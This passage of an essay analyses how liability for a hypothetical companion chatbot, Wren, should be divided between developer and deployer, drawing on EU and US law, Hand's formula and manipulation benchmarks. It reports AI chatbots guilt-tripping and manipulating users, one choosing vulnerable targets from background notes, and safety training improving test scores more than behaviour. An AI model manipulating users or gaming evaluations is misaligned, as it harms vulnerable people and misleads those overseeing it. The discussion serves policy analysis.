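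The Directive leaves most disputes of this kind to national law. It expressly upholds a customer's promise not to seek repayment only where the software supplier was a small business. Lawmakers wanted to protect start-ups that sell to large manufacturers, but chatbot suppliers often have more bargaining power than their customers. It is unclear how courts will treat a liability cap that a very large developer imposes on a small deployer.

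Companies can't use a contract to exclude or limit what they owe an injured person under the Directive. They have more freedom over financial losses, which the Directive doesn't cover. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan, which makes customers bear losses from an AI agent. Unless other consumer law made it invalid, a similar clause in Wren's terms might protect the company against claims for subscription fees, but not against a claim for depression.

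Developers also publish usage policies that restrict what deployers may do. Suppose the policy for Wren's model forbids manipulating users. The policy gives the developer a good reason to cut off a deployer that orders its chatbot to make people feel guilty. It is less useful when nobody gave such an order, because Wren's company sincerely believed it was complying. The policy also shows that the developer foresaw manipulation. A court may give the developer little credit for the policy if it never checks whether deployers follow it. But if the developer checks and finds reproachful goodbyes, it has the knowledge that could make it liable under American law.

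### A pending American bill

The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would explicitly divide liability between developers and deployers. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill in September 2025, and in August 2026 PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as only introduced. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product and unreasonably dangerous defects. The bill's definition of design covers "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer couldn't defend itself by saying nobody had planned the behaviour. Harm would include emotional distress, as well as distortion of a person's behaviour that a reasonable person would find highly offensive.

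A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss the claim against the deployer if the developer was part of the case and able to pay. If the developer was bankrupt or out of the court's reach, the deployer would be liable in its place and could then seek repayment from it. Contract terms that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable, including those between a developer and a deployer.

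The bill can be read in two conflicting ways in Wren's case. It counts a change as a substantial modification only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. A developer that sells a fine-tuning service anticipates fine-tuning, so on this reading Wren's company made no substantial modification, and the developer could end up paying for the effects of a filter it never saw. But the bill also defines a developer as anyone who designs a system, and its definition of design includes fine-tuning and choosing training data, which would make Wren's company a developer too.

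The second reading makes more sense because it puts liability on the company that chose the filter. Congress could remove the conflict by writing that reading into law.

### Wren in four versions

Suppose a user becomes clinically depressed after a year in which an AI product often reproached her when she said goodbye, and she can show that the reproaches contributed. How the developer and the deployer share responsibility depends on what made the reproaches common enough to hurt her.

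| Version | Control | Knowledge | Likely liability | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer uses the model unchanged | Developer shaped the model; deployer chose it for this use | Either could have tested it | Mainly the deployer | Whether a habit that is harmless elsewhere makes a model defective |
| Deployer's prompt asks for longer sessions | Mainly the deployer | Deployer knew its own aim; developer could have tested such prompts | Mainly the deployer | Whether the developer shares liability if an ordinary request produces pressure |
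| Deployer fine-tunes on return rate | Deployer, and the developer if it runs the training | Deployer knew the filter and held the conversations | Mainly the deployer | Whether selling fine-tuning counts as consent to its results |
| Developer trains the base model on user approval | Developer | Developer knew the reward signal; deployer saw only the results | Both in the EU; a stronger case against the developer in the US | Whether the AI Act's ban applies to a company that supplies only a model |

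When the deployer uses the model unchanged, the developer's best defence is that it sold a model for general use. A reproachful line is unusually risky in a companion app, and the deployer chose to put the model there. This defence is weaker if the developer advertised the model for companionship. It would also fail for some behaviour, such as encouraging a teenager's suicidal thoughts, which is dangerous in almost any product.

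A deployer that prompts the model to seek longer sessions is in a worse position, because it chose that aim. But it didn't mention guilt in the prompt, and not every model would respond by sulking. The developer of a model that does could have discovered this by trying a few obvious prompts. An American court could treat the sulking as a defect in the model, which is a component of the product. In Europe, the developer would argue that the deployer's design caused it.

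The case against the deployer is clearest when the model is fine-tuned on the return rate, as in the original Wren story, because the deployer chose the filter, kept the conversations and approved every release. The developer could say that the model was safe when it supplied it. That defence is weaker if the developer ran each round of training on its own servers and could have compared the model before and after. An American court might then find that the developer had helped to integrate the model into the app, although the car-seat case suggests that ordinary technical cooperation isn't enough.

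Responsibility shifts mostly to the developer when the developer trains the base model on users' approval. If Wren's company had written a careful prompt and never fine-tuned anything, it would still be liable to the user under the Directive, and the FTC could still order it to stop if the goodbyes were unfair or deceptive. But it would deserve little blame until complaints arrived, and it should be able to recover most of the damages from the developer if the licence allows. Once it had forty complaints, it could change models or warn users. If it forwarded the complaints, the developer would also know about the problem.

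Real products can combine these versions, and the combined effect is not the sum of the separate ones. Suppose the developer's training on approval raised the share of reproachful goodbyes from 5% to 15%, and the deployer then ran its filter for twenty rounds, each multiplying the odds by 1.15 as before. The share would reach about 74%. The training alone would have added 10 percentage points and the filter alone about 41. Together they add about 69, and the extra 18 points arise only when both are present.

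A European user could collect full damages from either company, regardless of this arithmetic. In American states where each defendant pays only its own share, such as Florida, a jury would have to assign each company a percentage of the fault, and it would have no formula for allocating those 18 points.

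## What should each party have to do to prevent it?

Besides asking how two companies should divide damages after a harm, economists who study accident law ask who could have prevented it, and at what cost. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that, justice aside, accident law should make the total cost of accidents as small as possible. That total includes the harm itself, the cost of preventing it, and the cost of courts and insurance (Schäfer and Schönenberger, 1998). If either of two parties could prevent a harm, the duty to prevent it should therefore fall on the one who can do so for less, whom economists call the cheapest cost avoider.

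The user is rarely the party best placed to prevent the harm. People who use the chatbot Wren could protect themselves by remembering, each time they say goodbye, that it isn't really waiting for them, but every user would have to do this every night. *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a company can change a design once, and then users don't have to be constantly careful.

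### When a precaution is worth its price

Even the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost doesn't have to prevent all of it. Learned Hand's formula, which compares the burden of a precaution with the probability and size of the harm, comes from a case about the *Anna C*, a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor in 1944, hit a tanker and sank with a cargo of flour. Two tugs nearby could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours and nobody noticed the leak. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, ruled that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, because tugs were constantly moving barges around the crowded harbour. He didn't require an attendant at all times, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He split the cost of the sinking equally among the owner and the two companies whose employees had failed to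 secure the barge.

Suppose Wren has 100,000 users, of whom 2,000 are vulnerable, and each vulnerable user has a 1% chance of suffering a harm valued at $100,000, such as a serious depression. The company should expect 20 such harms, or $2 million in total. A test on vulnerable users would cost $200,000, and acting on the results would halve the expected harm. The company should run the test because it would cost a fifth of the $1 million in harm it would be expected to prevent.

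A real company would have to guess these numbers, but the answer would hold even if the guesses were far off. The test would be worth paying for at any risk above 0.2%, or if it prevented more than a tenth of the harm. The answer depends much more on who can run the test and how many people it protects.

| Who acts | Cost | Expected harm avoided | Due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wren's company tests its own app | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | Yes |
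| A company with 2,000 users runs the same test | $200,000 | $20,000 | No |
| The developer tests once for fifty such companies | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | Yes |
| The developer tests for Wren without Wren's data and catches 5% of the harm | $200,000 | $100,000 | No |
| Wren's company prepares its data for $50,000 and the developer runs a full test | $250,000 | $1,000,000 | Yes |

Fifty small companies could each be right to skip the test, even though together they have as many vulnerable users as Wren. If only the developer can run the test, or if the developer can run it once for everyone, the duty should move to the developer. If only the deployer has the data, the deployer should supply it and the developer should use it.

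The formula is harder to apply when each company could take a different precaution. Suppose the developer could also retrain the model for $600,000, which would halve whatever harm remained. If neither company acts, each has passed up a precaution that would have prevented $1 million of harm, so both seem careless. But once Wren's company has run its test, retraining would prevent only another $500,000 of harm, which is less than it costs.

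Feldman and Kim (2005), in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, show that a court then has to choose whether to judge the developer by what Wren's company actually did or by what it ought to have done. Because the company skipped the test, the developer should have retrained under the first standard but is blameless under the second. Feldman and Kim think Hand judged parties by each other's actual behaviour, and show that this can give both sides an incentive to take the wrong precautions. Judging by actual behaviour still seems fairer when the developer knows that its customers don't test, because it can't reasonably plan as though they did.

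Even if a company runs every test the formula requires, some people will still be harmed. In the Wren example, $1 million of expected harm remains, and under a negligence rule the users bear it. Schäfer and Schönenberger imagine an activity that is worth 100 to its owner, requires precautions costing 80 and still causes 30 in damage. The owner gains 20 and carries on, even though the overall result is a loss of 10. Strict liability would make the owner pay for the damage, so the owner would give up the activity. It would also give Wren's company a reason to consider whether to train on return visits at all.

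### Who is the cheapest preventer?

Commentators disagree about whether the developer or the deployer is usually better placed to prevent harm. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that when a securities firm uses a general-purpose model, the firm is better placed than the developer to prevent breaches of securities law, partly because it can have its own compliance team. Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, objects that courts looking for whoever can prevent harm at the lowest cost tend to pick the most visible person, such as a doctor or loan officer, who has little control over how the system works. He would place liability on whoever can best observe and govern risk across the whole system. Signs of this ability include control over training data, the model's architecture and monitoring, and a view of all users.

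In Wren's case, these signs point to both the developer and the deployer. The developer controls the architecture and most of the training data, but the deployer chose the filter and is the only company that can see how all of Wren's users behave. Segal's argument is stronger against blaming a single doctor than against holding a deployer responsible for its own product.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) uses an economic model to compare developer and operator liability for AI systems that make things up. It concludes that making the operator liable is desirable only if this leads the operator to monitor the system, and that liability should move to the developer once the technology is accurate enough to make monitoring unnecessary. The operators in the model are experts who can check an answer before relying on it. Wren's company can't check every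 goodbye before a user reads it, but it can watch for patterns, and liability would give it a reason to.

### How well can companies measure manipulation?

A duty to test does little good if the tests don't work. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure both how often a model manipulates and how much it changes what people think and do. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, divided an imaginary investment between two funds, or chose between two invented food supplements.

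Some participants then discussed the question with the model, which argued for one side. The researchers had told the model to use manipulative tactics with one group, and had given it only a hidden goal with another group and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that favoured one side. Everyone then gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

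An automated judge searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of the model's replies when researchers had asked for such tactics, and in 8.8% when they had given the model only a goal. The 8.8% figure is more relevant to unintended manipulation, although the researchers had still given the model a hidden aim.

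The raw counts show how many people changed sides among those who had started out on the opposite side from the model or the cards:

| Topic | Model told to manipulate | Model given only a goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

How often the model used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict its effect on people. On public policy, it used them more than three times as often when told to, but it changed about as many minds either way. On health, instructions to manipulate did make a difference, though Akbulut and colleagues didn't count tactics in those conversations. The model also gave ordinary reasons, so people who changed sides weren't necessarily manipulated.

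Participants were less likely to adopt the model's view in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear. Guilt may not work, or the model may have used it when someone was already resisting. A company therefore can't measure harm just by counting guilt trips. It can't rely on the effects alone either, because a guilt trip is a poor way to treat a user even when it fails.

Results from one setting only weakly predicted results in others. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. None of the studies covered companionship or vulnerable groups, and King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Google DeepMind uses these tests on its own models and has released the materials. But its *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful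 manipulation under misuse, which suggests a concern with people who deliberately use the model to manipulate others. A developer could pass such a check without learning anything about Wren's goodbyes.

The automated judge was correct about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set chosen to include borderline ones. Simulated participants also gave misleading results. The model's replies to them contained manipulative tactics more than twice as often as its replies to real people.

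Cheaper tests use no human participants. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, all now outdated, with 660 prompts designed to provoke dark patterns, and used other models to judge the replies. On average, 48% of replies contained the dark pattern being tested, ranging from 30% to 61% by model. The category closest to Wren covers attempts to build a friendship with the user, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is. The rate in that category averaged 77%, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

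These figures don't measure how often the models behave this way in ordinary use. Kran and colleagues couldn't test the private system prompts of real products, and one reply can't reveal a pattern that develops over months. Replies alone also can't establish their conclusion that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products. Their most useful result for dividing duties is that models from the same company tended to score alike, which suggests that the developer's choices matter.

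*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), comes closer to a usable release check. They simulated six-turn conversations with teenagers and adults, and an automated judge scored ten models on 809 measures of wellbeing. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. Experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, but they may still disagree about the measures themselves. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ask, for example, where appropriate affirmation becomes harmful flattery.

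### Duties that match each company's powers

The developer should test its model for manipulation in the settings where customers actually use it, because a good result in finance is weak evidence of how the model will behave as a companion. It should also limit the weight it gives user approval in training, and compare versions trained with and without it. If it sells fine-tuning and runs the training itself, it can test the model before and after. For Wren, a few hundred simulated goodbyes would have shown the change.

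The deployer has more control over what counts as success. Wren's company could ask users a week later whether they were glad they had come back. It could also stop treating anything that happens after a reproachful goodbye as evidence that the conversation was good. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* defines relationship-based dark patterns, and reviewers could use that definition to look for tactics other than guilt.

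Only the deployer can examine how a new version affects different groups of its users, and this may require fewer users than a company expects. In the earlier A/B test example, the new version raised vulnerable users' return rate from 50% to 80%. By the standard formula, a company needs about 36 vulnerable users on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the test needs about 1,800 users per version. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% would require about 78,000 users per version.

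The company should find vulnerable users without building a file that would help someone exploit them. It could recruit volunteers who say they are lonely, or study its heaviest users separately. It should keep labels such as "lonely" or "heavy user" away from the model, because the chatbot in the experiment by Williams and colleagues used background notes to choose which users to manipulate.

A week-long A/B test can't show how a year of reproach from a product affects its users. The deployer could keep a small random group on an older version for several months and compare that group with other users on how well they sleep, how often they see friends and whether they approve of their own use. Someone must be able to stop a release based on the results, and that person's bonus shouldn't depend on user retention. The company should decide which results would block a release before it sees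 them.

Each company also needs information that only the other has. The developer should tell deployers whether it trained on user approval, what kinds of manipulation it tested for, which prompts or kinds of fine-tuning made the model more manipulative, and when it changes the model. Wren's company should tell the developer that it runs a companion app, whether children use it, what its filter rewards, and what users complain about. It should remove personal details from any conversations it shares.

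A duty to test and report would also weaken the legal incentive to stay ignorant, since a company would already be at fault for not testing.

### Would stricter duties make chatbots worse?

Companies that fear lawsuits might make their chatbots colder, which would be a loss for some users. Kran and colleagues cite research in which human-like chatbots comforted people, made them less lonely and reduced suicidal thoughts. But a duty to avoid guilt trips doesn't forbid friendliness, and the Flourish app used no emotional pressure when users said goodbye. Kran and colleagues also cite an experiment on recommendation algorithms in which promoting more prosocial content reduced antidemocratic feeling without making the experience worse. This is only a partial answer, because for some people the warmth itself causes dependence.

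Making a chatbot less clingy can hurt people who already depend on it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes how users got used to a companion's particular kind of affection and suffered when its behaviour changed. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers, one user reports a panic attack after waking to find the site down. Some users also felt that a model update had replaced the companion they knew. A deployer should therefore warn users and make such changes gradually, unless the behaviour is dangerous enough to stop at once. The distress is also a reason to test before release, when nobody is attached to the behaviour yet.

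For a company of Wren's size, with 100,000 users, the $200,000 test would cost $2 per user. Strict liability for the remaining $1 million would add $10 per user, a noticeable but manageable increase for someone who pays $120 a year. A company with 2,000 users would have to charge each of them $100 for the same test and might close instead. This is another reason to let the developer run the test for many companies at once.

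Measures of wellbeing can also become unreliable once a company trains on them. If Wren's company rewarded the chatbot whenever users said they felt better, the chatbot might learn to steer them away from talking about sadness. Kran and colleagues suggest fine-tuning models on DarkBench, but a company could then no longer treat a good DarkBench score as independent evidence. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, extra safety training improved test scores more than behaviour. Companies can reduce the problem by training on some measures and keeping others for the release check, preferably held by an outside tester. They will still have to read conversations, because any fixed set of measures leaves something out.

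### When each company waits for the other

If both companies have duties, each may hope that the other will do the work. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) gives the example of two bystanders on opposite sides of a river in which someone is drowning. Suppose a court will later blame whichever bystander could have helped more easily, but neither knows how hard a rescue would be for the other. Each then has too little reason to act, because the rescuer alone bears the burden of a rescue that protects both from liability.

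One proposed remedy is for a regulator to fine anyone who skips a required precaution, whether or not an accident follows, so that neither party benefits from waiting for the other to act. Another is for the law to let whoever takes the precaution recover some of the cost from the other party.

They assume the parties are strangers with no time to negotiate, whereas a developer and a deployer have a contract and can specify in it who runs each test. But a large developer might use that contract to push all the testing onto small customers who can't see how it trained the model. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the developer to test the model for use as a companion before selling it to companion apps, and letting it charge them a share of the cost. In the earlier example, each of the fifty small companies would pay $4,000 and avoid $20,000 of expected harm to its users.
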